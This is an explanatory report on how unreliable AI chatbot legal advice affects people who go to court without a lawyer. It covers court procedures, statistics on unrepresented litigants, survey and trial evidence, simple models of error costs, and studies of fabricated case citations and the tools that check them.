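# Unreliable AI legal help and the people least able to check it

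## People who go to court without a lawyer, and why they ask chatbots

Courts in the United States and in England and Wales let people conduct their own civil cases without a lawyer. Someone who does this is an unrepresented litigant, called "pro se" in American courts and a "litigant in person" in British ones. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, these litigants have been able to put their questions to AI chatbots, which answer in plain language, at any hour, for little or no money. Some of the answers are wrong. Unrepresented litigants usually lack the training and databases that a lawyer would use to catch the errors, and may act on a wrong answer in a case about a home, a debt or a child.

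AI errors may do the most harm to people with the least help. These people may also gain the most from chatbots, because for many of them the alternative is no help at all.

Lynn White, who lived in a mobile home in Long Beach, California, fell behind on her payments, faced eviction and lost a jury trial. According to Marcus in *The Independent*, White could not afford a lawyer, and a court-appointed one had lost the first round. She represented herself on appeal, using ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity to look for mistakes in the judge's rulings, research earlier cases and draft her papers. She won, which overturned the eviction and, according to Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*, spared her tens of thousands of dollars in penalties. "I never, ever, ever, ever could have won this appeal without AI," she told NBC News. Reporters find winners like White more easily than tenants who followed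 bad advice and moved out, so her story is poor evidence of how often this works. It does show what is at stake, and that a layperson may not learn whether a draft was any good until the court rules, as happened with White.

### A civil case from notice to judgment

An eviction in California involves two deadlines that are easy to confuse. The landlord first gives the tenant a written notice, before any court is involved. If the notice is for unpaid rent, the tenant has three days to pay or leave, not counting weekends and court holidays, according to the legal website Terms.Law. If the tenant does neither, the landlord can file a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit and states what the landlord wants and the facts the claim is based on. The tenant receives the complaint with a summons, the formal notice that a response is due.

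The tenant then has ten days, again leaving out weekends and court holidays, to file an answer, according to Justice in Aging's *Eviction Defense Primer* (2026), a set of training slides from an American advocacy group for older people. An answer responds to the landlord's allegations and raises any defences. A tenant who misses the deadline faces a default judgment, which is a judgment against a party who did not respond, even if the tenant had a good defence. Officers can then remove the tenant and the tenant's belongings from the home. The Legal Design Lab at Stanford Law School notes that some tenants learn of the lawsuit only when the sheriff warns them of the lock-out. They can then file a motion to set aside, which asks the court to reopen the case.

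Other civil cases follow the same outline with different deadlines. Instead of answering, a defendant can often file a motion asking the judge to dismiss the case, usually arguing that the law would give the plaintiff nothing even if every alleged fact were true. How much a complaint must contain to survive depends on the court. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) explains that US federal courts require facts that make the claim plausible, while most state courts require only that the complaint tell the other side what the dispute is about. A dismissal ends the case without a decision for the plaintiff, often before the other side has answered. Some dismissals allow the plaintiff to fix the complaint and file again, but others are final.

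Few cases reach trial, and many end in settlement, where the parties agree on terms and the judge never decides who was right. In the last quarter of 2025, the county courts in England and Wales received 454,000 claims and held 13,000 trials, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). So for most people, going to court means preparing documents and keeping track of dates, which is the kind of work a chatbot can take on.

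### What a citation is, and how a lawyer checks one

Lawyers in both countries argue from earlier decisions, which they identify by citation. In the citation *Haines v. Kerner*, 404 U.S. 519 (1972), the names are the parties, and the rest shows that the case was decided in 1972 and starts on page 519 of volume 404 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions. *Haines* is the source of the rule that federal judges should read unrepresented litigants' filings charitably.

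A lawyer who sees this citation in a draft first looks it up to check that it leads to a case with that name. The lawyer then reads the decision to find out whether the court ruled on the point in question or only mentioned it in passing. Next, the lawyer runs the case through a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, in case one of them has overruled it. Finally, the lawyer checks whether the decision binds the court that will hear the lawyer's case or is only something the judge may find persuasive.

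Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a cited decision exists in a minute or two, because several free websites carry American court decisions. Working out what a decision holds takes practice, and the main citators, which show whether a decision is still good law, charge for subscriptions. So a layperson can fairly easily catch a fabricated citation, meaning a reference to a decision that does not exist or whose name and citation number do not match. A real case that does not support the argument is much harder to spot. Lawyers also file fabricated citations. In 2023 a judge found that a leading Los Angeles eviction firm's brief for a landlord cited two decisions that did not exist, according to eDiscovery Today's *Leading Eviction Law Firm Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2023).

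### How many people have no lawyer, and in which cases

The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer varies widely by court. In the year to September 2025, US federal district courts took in 303,563 civil cases, of which 89,971, or 30%, were pro se, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Pro Se and Non-Pro Se Filings, by District*. More than half of those came from prisoners, nearly all of whom file without a lawyer. Among non-prisoner cases, the share was 17%, up from a long-run average of about 11% before chatbots spread. The non-prisoners without a lawyer are mostly people who chose to sue. Shah and Levy count 39,167 non-prisoner cases in fiscal 2025 in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer, against 3,896 in which only the defendant did. The share also varies by subject. In the years before capable chatbots, 51% of cases in the main civil rights category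 were pro se, as were 31% of foreclosures and 18% of job discrimination cases, but only 3% of patent cases.

State courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, and the typical litigant without a lawyer in those courts is a defendant. Nobody has an exact national count of these litigants. SRLN's *How Many SRLs?* (2019) explains that more than 15,000 courts hear civil disputes and that the standard counting method requires each to customise its case-management software. The usual estimate comes from a National Center for State Courts study of more than 900,000 cases from 2012 and 2013. In over three-quarters of them, at least one side, usually the defendant, had no lawyer, according to a summary in NCCRC's *3/4 of civil cases have one unrepresented party* (2015).

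That study is old, but newer figures from Colorado are consistent with it. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026. In the state's county courts, where most civil cases are debt collection and many of the rest are evictions, 17% of parties who filed a case had no lawyer, compared with 96% of those who had to respond. The table compares these figures with those for Colorado's other courts, a 2019 count of Los Angeles County evictions that eDiscovery Today cites, and defended county court claims in England and Wales.

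| Cases | Filing side without a lawyer | Responding side without a lawyer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado county courts (debt, eviction) | 17% | 96% | Colorado Judicial Branch |
| Colorado district courts (other civil cases) | 16% | 61% | Colorado Judicial Branch |
| Colorado family cases | 76% | 74% | Colorado Judicial Branch |
| Los Angeles County evictions | 12% | 97% | eDiscovery Today |
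| England and Wales, defended claims, late 2025 | 20% | 58% | Ministry of Justice |

The English row looks milder partly because it covers only claims that somebody defended, whereas the Colorado figures cover every party on record and so presumably include people who never replied. Such people are most of those who lose in England and Wales, where 93% of the 1.2 million county court judgments in 2025 were default judgments. A chatbot could change the position of some of these defendants just by getting them to respond on time, even if its legal reasoning was poor.

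In family cases, often neither side has a lawyer. In Colorado, this was true of 68% of family cases. In England and Wales, neither side had a lawyer in 47% of private family cases in 2025, and both sides had one in only 15%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* (2026). These private cases are mostly disputes between parents over children. When neither side has a lawyer, both may rely on chatbots, leaving only the judge to notice a mistake.

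### Why they go without one

Many people go to court without a lawyer because they can't afford one. In April 2013 the government withdrew legal aid, the public funding that pays for lawyers, from most private family disputes in England and Wales. The Law Gazette reported that the share of family cases in which neither side had a lawyer rose from about 17% at that point to 34% by 2016.

Often the case is simply too small. Of the 388,000 money claims that English and Welsh county courts received in the last quarter of 2025, 191,000 were for less than £500, and a solicitor could easily cost more than that. Shah and Levy put the general point as an inequality. A person hires a lawyer when

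$$p \le E[Y^{R} - Y^{P}] + c$$

where *p* is the lawyer's price, *Y*<sup>R</sup> is the result with a lawyer, *Y*<sup>P</sup> the result without one, *E* marks an expected value, and *c* is what the work of doing it alone costs the person in time and trouble. Suppose a lawyer charges $2,000, would improve the expected result by $900 and would save $500 worth of effort. The sensible choice is to go alone. A chatbot that drafts documents lowers *c* and may raise *Y*<sup>P</sup>, so more people will find it worth representing themselves, including some who would otherwise never have sued.

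This fits plaintiffs better than defendants, because someone who has received a summons can't choose to drop the matter. The inequality also assumes that a person who would benefit from a lawyer can pay for one. A tenant three months behind on rent might not have $2,000 for a lawyer, even if hiring one would gain them far more than that.

### Who asks chatbots, and for what

The best evidence on who asks chatbots for legal help comes from a UK survey by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. JUSTICE announced the results in September 2026 in *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), and a longer account, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, gives the details. The researchers questioned 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026 through Prolific, an online survey platform, with quotas for age, gender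 and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the past two years, and 233 of them, or 16.3%, had used a chatbot for help, information or advice about it.

Seventy-seven of the 233 shared their conversations. Most often they asked about their rights and options over faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions or dismissal from a job. Some asked what would happen in court, including one who, the Law Gazette reported, wanted to know how to address the magistrates. Requests for help with drafting were nearly as common. People asked the chatbot to sharpen or soften a complaint letter or to write one from scratch, and one person whom a bailiff was chasing for council tax wanted a script for the phone call.

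Some people already had lawyers and were checking up on them. One pasted in a solicitor's email and asked the chatbot to put it in "normal person language". Another was unhappy that a solicitor handling a property purchase had checked a building's height on Google Maps. Others were frightened and wanted reassurance, or wanted the chatbot to agree with their view of a possible medical negligence claim. People chose which chats to hand over, so the 77 chats are a better guide to the range of requests than to how common each one is.

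The survey also counts against the simple version of the assumption that the people least able to cope rely most on AI. Only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, had used AI alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, they still used more other sources than non-users did. Chatbot users were younger, more often male and more often in work. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of 18-to-24-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, or to a legal helpline.

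However, only 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of non-users. Most of the chatbot users who had not gone to a solicitor did have at least one other source of help. Checking with a friend, a search engine and a government web page may reveal a wrong deadline, but is less likely to reveal a plausible misreading of a tenancy agreement. The survey cannot show whether these people would have hired a solicitor if they had not used a chatbot.

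It is unclear how far the results generalize. People who answer surveys on Prolific are online and comfortable there, so the sample leaves out the people JUSTICE worries about most, those without digital access. A dispute in the past two years is also a much broader category than a court case, so few of the 1,428 respondents may have resembled the debtors and tenants in Colorado's county courts, where a person who turned to a chatbot might well have had no other help. Shah and Levy had no demographic data on people who file in American federal courts, so their records can't show who the survey missed.

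### Using AI most, having nothing else, being least able to check

Arguments about AI and access to justice tend to run together three groups of people who only partly overlap.

British evidence suggests that the heaviest users of chatbots for legal help are fairly young, employed and already asking other people for advice. An example would be a 23-year-old with a deposit dispute who asks ChatGPT, a parent and Citizens Advice. Such users may see the most wrong answers because they ask the most questions, but the other people they ask may tell them when an answer is wrong.

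People with no other source of help are a different population. They include the few survey respondents who used AI alone, people who never use a chatbot, and probably many defendants in debt and eviction courts. A pensioner without internet access who ignores a county court claim can lose by default judgment, but not because of an AI error. The most this pensioner could lose through AI is a share of its benefits.

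The people least able to check a chatbot's legal answer are those least likely to discover an error before they act on it. Their chances depend on knowledge, time, money and access to sources. Even someone with a lawyer may be unable to check. For example, a client who asks a chatbot whether a solicitor behaved properly may be unable to judge either the solicitor or the chatbot. An educated person who works full time may also be unable to check if a response to the court is due in ten days.

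How well a person can check an answer also depends on the question. A tenant can confirm the courthouse's address in a minute and read the response deadline off the summons, but may have no way to check whether a broken heater is a defence to a claim for unpaid rent.

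## How a wrong answer becomes a loss for different users

The same wrong answer from a chatbot can harm a tenant much more than a lawyer, because the lawyer may spot the error and discard the answer, while the tenant may file it with the court. A user's loss from errors depends on how often the answers are wrong, how often the user notices in time, and how much harm an unnoticed error does. Whether the user should ask at all also depends on how much the right answers help.

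### What an answer is worth

Suppose a user acts on every answer except those they find to be wrong, which they discard. On average, each answer is then worth

$$V = (1 - e)\,b - e(1 - d)L$$

The error rate *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, and the detection rate *d* is the share of wrong answers that the user catches before acting. Acting on a right answer brings a gain *b*, and acting on a wrong one brings a loss *L*, both measured against the user's next-best option, which might be a lawyer, a leaflet or nothing. A wrong answer that the user catches counts as zero, because it leaves them where they would have been without the chatbot.

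The numbers in this example are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| | Lawyer | Unrepresented tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Detection rate, *d* | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gain from a right answer, *b* | 1 | 3 |
| Loss from an undetected error, *L* | 4 | 10 |
| Expected loss from errors, *e*(1 − *d*)*L* | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| Net value, *V* | 0.86 | 0.6 |

The tenant's expected loss from wrong answers is 45 times the lawyer's, because the tenant gets twice as many, misses nine times as large a share of them, and loses two and a half times as much on each one missed. The difference in detection matters most, because if the tenant could check answers as well as the lawyer, the expected loss would fall from 1.8 to 0.2. Halving how often the tenant gets a wrong answer would only reduce it to 0.9.

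The tenant still gains overall, because right answers contribute 2.4, and continues to gain until the error rate passes 25%. The lawyer gains until the error rate reaches about 71%, so at some error rates a chatbot might reasonably answer the lawyer and decline to answer the tenant.

The formula leaves out the burden of checking. Including it would lower the net value for everyone, and a burden of 0.6 in time and trouble would erase the tenant's whole gain. Users would also partly choose their detection rate, by deciding how much to check. Raising the tenant's rate from 0.1 to 0.5 would prevent 0.8 of expected loss, so the tenant should be willing to accept a burden of up to 0.8 to achieve it. The same improvement would be worth only 0.16 to a lawyer who also started at 0.1. The tenant therefore has more reason to check, but probably also finds it more burdensome, for example because visiting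 an advice clinic means losing a day's wages.

A chatbot's answer can also make people check less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a decision maker who can pay for more information before choosing. In one example, the choice is whether to treat a patient. Treatment helps severe cases a great deal and low-risk cases a little, but harms a third group. An AI system correctly identifies every severe case, and the decision maker then stops ordering tests, so low-risk patients miss out on helpful treatment. Decisions turn out about 17.6% worse than without AI, but the decision maker is still better off overall because the savings on tests outweigh the worse decisions.

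A tenant who skips the advice clinic because a chatbot has already answered may be making a similar trade. But the decision maker in the model knows how reliable the AI is. A tenant who overestimates a chatbot's reliability could skip a visit that was well worth losing the day's wages.

### Why averages hide the loss

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are like the lawyer and half are like the tenant. The average error rate is 0.15, the average share of errors missed is 0.5 and the average loss from a missed error is 7. Multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 0.525 per answer. The true average is 0.92, halfway between the lawyer's 0.04 and the tenant's 1.8.

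Multiplying the averages underestimates the harm here because the three quantities are not independent. The users who get the most wrong answers also miss the most and lose the most from each one they miss. Even if a company measured all three averages perfectly, its estimate would be 43% too low. If it measured the detection rate only among lawyers, its estimate would be 0.105, about a ninth of the true figure.

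A company could reduce its average error rate while increasing the harm. Suppose an update cuts the lawyer's error rate from 10% to 2% but raises the tenant's from 20% to 24%. The average error rate falls from 15% to 13%, but the average loss rises from 0.92 to about 1.08.

Only data can show how far real users follow this pattern. The chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey drew on more sources of help than other people with legal disputes, which suggests that some heavy users are more likely to catch errors than the invented tenant is. The underestimate would be smaller among such users.

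### Three meanings of "harmed most"

The claim that AI errors harm a group most could mean that the group loses the most from errors, gains the least from AI overall, or ends up worse off than it would have been without AI. The invented tenant loses by far the most from errors and gains somewhat less overall than the lawyer, but is still better off with the chatbot.

Small changes to the numbers change the result. If a right answer were worth 5 to the tenant instead of 3, the tenant's net gain would be 2.2, more than twice the lawyer's. If it were worth 2, the tenant would have a net loss of 0.2 from using the chatbot. In both cases the tenant would still lose 1.8 to errors. Court cases in which chatbots misled people are therefore evidence about losses from errors, but they can't show whether those people would do better without chatbots.

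The chatbot's value depends heavily on what the user would have done without it. Two tenants might be equally bad at checking answers and face the same error rate as before. Without the chatbot, the first would have ignored the court papers and lost by default judgment. A right answer could save this tenant's home, and a wrong one would do little harm because the tenant would have lost anyway. With *b* at 6 and *L* at 1, the net value is 4.62. The second tenant would have gone to a free clinic and received good advice. A right answer from the chatbot would add little to the clinic's advice, and a wrong one could lose a case that the clinic would have won. With *b* at 0.5 and *L* at 10, the net value is −1.4.

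So people with no other help may gain the most from an unreliable chatbot, even if they can't check its answers. The people left worse off may be those who would otherwise have used something better. But a default judgment isn't always the worst outcome, because a bad filing can bring new costs, such as a court penalty. Those costs would raise *L* for the tenant who started with nothing to lose.

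### Trials in which weaker users gained most

Research on AI at work gives some reason to expect large gains for the least skilled people. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents for a large business software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies. Agents who had it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

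The agents judged the suggestions themselves and could edit or ignore them, but they did so in favourable conditions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the system might offer no suggestion on topics for which it had too little training data. Customers could also say straight away that a fix hadn't worked, or ask for a manager.

In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) had law students take exams with and without help from OpenAI's GPT-4. Students at the bottom of the class improved greatly with its help, while those at the top did worse. GPT-4 helped with simple multiple-choice questions but made no significant difference on complex essays.

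*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) used tasks closer to a junior lawyer's work. Fifty-nine students drafted a complaint, a contract, a page of an employee handbook and a client memo. Each student used GPT-4 for two tasks and no AI for the other two, and the professors graded the work without knowing which pieces had been written with GPT-4. On a four-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average grade by 0.17 for the complaint, 0.24 for the contract and 0.07 for the handbook, and lowered it by 0.07 for the memo. Only the contract result was statistically significant. The time savings were clearer, ranging from 12% to 32%.

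Weaker students gained more than stronger ones on the complaint and the contract, the two tasks where GPT-4 helped most. Without GPT-4, a student who scored one point higher than another on a different task typically scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint. With GPT-4, the difference was 0.16 points.

The students decided what to keep from GPT-4's output, but even the weakest of them were far better placed to judge it than a typical tenant. They attended a top US law school and had watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4 for legal work. The researchers also gave them the legal rules for the complaint and the cases for the memo. Only the handbook task required them to find the law themselves, and GPT-4 made little difference to their grades on that task.

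Newer trials have used better tools, but still with law students. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 study by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz with about 100 students. Those who used AI to draw together legal sources did 50% to 70% better than those who did not. When all the students then used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues found that Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources before it answers, did not increase hallucinations (false statements made up by AI).

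A trial in Argentina tested people more like the general public. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults to work out what had gone wrong in a business and explain it in reply to an email from a fictional boss. They randomly gave some participants an assistant that used GPT-4.1. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) without the assistant and by 0.139, about a quarter as much, with it.

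Here too the participants had to judge the AI's suggestions, but their documents contained everything they needed to do so. The most they could lose by giving a poor reply was a bonus of about $18. The students who worked with GPT-4 risked a lower grade in an experiment, and the support agents risked an annoyed customer. These trials are good evidence that weaker users benefit more from right answers, but they provide little evidence about what happens when someone loses a home because of an unnoticed error.

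### A trial in which weaker users lost

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a trial in which users had their own money at stake. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and randomly assigned them either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or business training guides. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions, and nobody checked these before the owners acted on them. The researchers then surveyed the owners about their revenues and profits.

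The assistant had no significant effect on average. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed. The weaker owners were especially likely to cut their prices or spend more on advertising, generic suggestions that can easily lose money. The stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their businesses, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car wash detergent. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

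The assistant harmed the weaker owners in this trial, who ended up worse off than similar owners without it. This happened even though the alternative, a training guide, was poor. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business. The owners were also fairly well educated, and the median owner had a college degree.

This is only one trial, however, and owners reported their own earnings. The analysis of which advice people followed was exploratory. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and better models help most where users can't check. In the invented example, cutting the error rate by one percentage point is worth 0.12 to the tenant and 0.014 to the lawyer. If both error rates fell by the same proportion, the tenant's net gain would exceed the lawyer's once the tenant's error rate dropped below about 18%.

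### Who has to judge the output

Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They use "judgement burden" to mean the expertise and effort a person needs to separate good AI output from bad before using it. They argue that weaker users gain most when the output is reliably good or someone else has already checked it, but that stronger users gain more when people must sort through advice of uneven quality themselves.

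A trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants fits this account, because it produced both results with the same kind of user. According to Cruces and colleagues, AI improved the work of weaker consultants by about 43% and of stronger ones by 17% on tasks that the AI could do well. Dang and Nguyen report that on a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who didn't.

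Dang and Nguyen's own evidence comes from a first-year economics course at a British university. In 2024/25, the teachers of one half of the course gave students AI-generated podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides, all of which a named teaching assistant had checked and corrected. Dang and Nguyen compared the exam marks for the two halves in that year and the year before, for 170 students in all. The checked materials were associated with an increase of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three quarters of the increase came from the bottom fifth of marks.

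This agrees with the theory but doesn't test it directly, because no students received unchecked AI materials. Extra study guides might help weak students most whether or not anyone had checked them, as Dang and Nguyen acknowledge. Students may also have moved revision time to the half of the course with the new materials. The Argentine trial is harder to explain, since less educated people there judged the AI's output themselves and still caught up. The theory can explain that result only if the output was good enough, or the documents clear enough, that people needed little expertise to judge the output.

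### When the user never finds out

A shop owner who cuts prices on a chatbot's advice and then earns less may never learn that the advice was bad, because business might have slowed anyway. Economists call a product or service a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that other goods are easier to judge. Drivers already know what petrol is like, shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them, and people learn whether a wine is good by drinking it. But after a car repair, a driver can leave the garage in a working car without knowing whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) notes that the customer's worry continues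 even after the repair is done and the bill paid.

People often can't judge the quality of legal advice even after acting on it, except on points that are easy to look up, such as the courthouse's address. A tenant who loses in court may not know whether the advice was bad or the case was hopeless, and a tenant who settles never learns what the judge would have decided. Using a chatbot more therefore doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting its wrong answers, and a tenant might even recommend the chatbot that lost them a good defence. A lawyer who handles evictions every week at least sees how similar arguments turn out.

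User satisfaction is a poor guide for the same reason. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. AI assistance shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers detected no fall in the number of customers who had to try again.

Most research on credence goods concerns experts who cheat, such as a mechanic who recommends a repair that the car doesn't need. A chatbot can mislead a tenant without anyone intending it. But competition may do little to correct either problem, since a company may not win more customers by reducing errors they can't see.

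## Which legal errors AI systems make and how hard each is to check

A tenant's chance of catching a wrong answer depends heavily on the type of error. If the answer cites a court decision that doesn't exist, the tenant can search for it and find nothing. An omitted defence is harder to catch because a tenant who has never heard of it won't know to search for it.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types. The easiest to catch is a case that does not exist, such as "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited in Nevada. A citation that names one case but leads to another takes slightly more care to catch, because the reader has to compare the names. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, but the number after the name belonged to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

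A wrong page number can be hard to catch because free copies of decisions often lack the official page breaks. The error may do little harm, since the case can still support the argument. To catch a false quotation, the reader needs to search the full text of the decision for the quoted words. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed a sentence to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision that doesn't contain it.

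It takes legal skill to notice that a real case does not support the point it is cited for. Another lawyer in Pennsylvania cited a state appeals court decision for a rule about what someone suing for defamation must show, but the decision contained nothing on the subject.

Two other errors can occur without a bad citation. A chatbot may state a real rule that applies in another state or that a legislature has since changed. To catch this error, the user has to know which law governs the case and whether it is current. The chatbot may also leave out a deadline or a defence, leaving the user no statement to check.

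### How often chatbots invent cases

Liu and colleagues asked eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, to draft legal documents. The researchers wrote 92 prompts by working backwards from court filings that contained fabricated citations. One prompt asked for an objection on behalf of a woman with no income of her own, after a judge recommended against letting her sue without paying the fees in advance. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener, a free website, and Westlaw, a subscription database.

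GPT-3.5 fabricated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase is too large to be due to chance.

These rates are per citation, and the models averaged about 11 citations per document. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fabricated, about half of all documents with ten citations would contain at least one fabrication. At 1.23%, the share would be about 12%. Fabrications probably cluster in certain documents, which would make both shares lower.

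Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less well-known ones. Courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 draft more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case in some GPT-4o drafts. Obscure cases are harder to check, partly because free databases are more likely to lack them.

The measure counts only cases that don't exist and names that don't match. It doesn't count invented quotations from real cases, or real cases that contradict the draft's description of them, so Liu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound. They also checked 300 older AI answers that stated what a given case had decided. Only 42 were right, even though the researchers had tried to include as many reliable answers as possible.

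Those 300 answers came from a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, who found that general-purpose models made false statements on at least 58% of legal questions, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). In 2025 Magesh and colleagues reported rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal tools that look up sources before answering. Both studies tested products that are now at least two years old. They also counted wrong answers per question, so their figures can't be compared with a rate per citation.

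When models without a search tool can't find a case, they usually name one anyway. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) described legal questions from real court decisions to 21 models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, and asked for the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of the low-scoring answers named specific cases. Some of these cases may have been real and relevant, since the scoring gave credit only for cases the court had cited. The models scored between 40 and 96 when asked to check a citation instead of supplying one.

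### What automated checkers catch

If AI is better at checking citations than at producing them, it could check its own drafts. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of those. The other 300 were the older AI answers about what cases had decided. They then gave several models search tools and had them look for errors in 390 of the texts.

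Recall is the share of the errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The F1 score combines recall *R* and precision *P*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, for an F1 of 55.0%. In documents with 100 errors, it would find about 84 and raise about 120 false alarms. Without search tools, its recall was 58.2%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8, had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%, for an F1 of 68.8%. In the same documents, it would find about 63 errors and raise about 20 false alarms.

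Claude Code has the higher F1, but a law clerk with a Westlaw subscription might still prefer GPT-5 and work through its false alarms. A tenant who can't tell which warnings are false might delete good arguments or start ignoring all warnings.

| Error | What a person needs to catch it | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | A free search | 100% | 93.5% |
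| Name and reference do not match | A free search and a comparison of names | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | A copy with official page numbers, often behind a paywall | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | The full text | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Real case does not support the point | The full text and the skill to understand it | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong jurisdiction or outdated law | Knowledge of which law applies, and often a paid citator | Not tested | Not tested |
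| Missed deadline or defence | Knowledge that it exists | Not tested | Not tested |

The planted errors were somewhat artificial. The non-existent citations referred to law report series that don't exist, so a fake that names a real series might be harder to spot. The false quotations differed from the real ones by only a word or two, so a wholly invented quotation might be easier to spot. Real briefs are also much longer than these excerpts, which typically contained two citations, yet GPT-5 still used all 30 of its allowed steps on 29.5% of the excerpts.

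When GPT-5 checked citations, it missed about one in six of those that misstated a case, the error that Liu and colleagues consider most likely to change a result. So if a checker like this found no errors, that would be good evidence that the cases exist but weaker evidence that they help the person citing them.

### Who can look up a case

American court decisions are public, but no free service holds them all. PACER, the federal courts' official system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free, but it does not show whether a decision is still good law, and it lacked about 10% of the 27,949 citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. Most of the missing citations used the private numbering of Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. About a fifth of the decisions that the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no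 page numbers, which helps explain why the checkers did so badly on citations to the wrong page.

A failed search on a free site is therefore weak evidence that a case is fake. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as errors. GPT-5 marked 25%, partly because it looked for other evidence, such as later decisions that cited the same case. A layperson who tries only one free site could also mistake a genuine case for a fake and drop a good precedent.

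*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that a measured fabrication rate depends on how complete the checking database is, so gaps in the database can also distort research. Even with a fuller database, checking whether a citation exists misses many fabrications, although the citations it flags are usually fabricated.

Access could be more equal, as it is in Canada, where the legal profession runs CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. According to one 2025 Canadian ruling, finding out whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume that checking is so easy, and the people who would have to check often can't pay for Westlaw.

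### The right rule for another state

A search can make a wrong answer look right if the rule is real but belongs to another state. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested this with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, for which each state has its own income limits. Feng asked two 2026 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and asked each of the 153 questions twice.

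GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's limit both times on 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10. For example, when asked about infants in New Mexico, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's limit of 405% of the poverty line. The models also repeatedly gave an old figure for the right state, GPT-5.6 Sol on 16 questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22.

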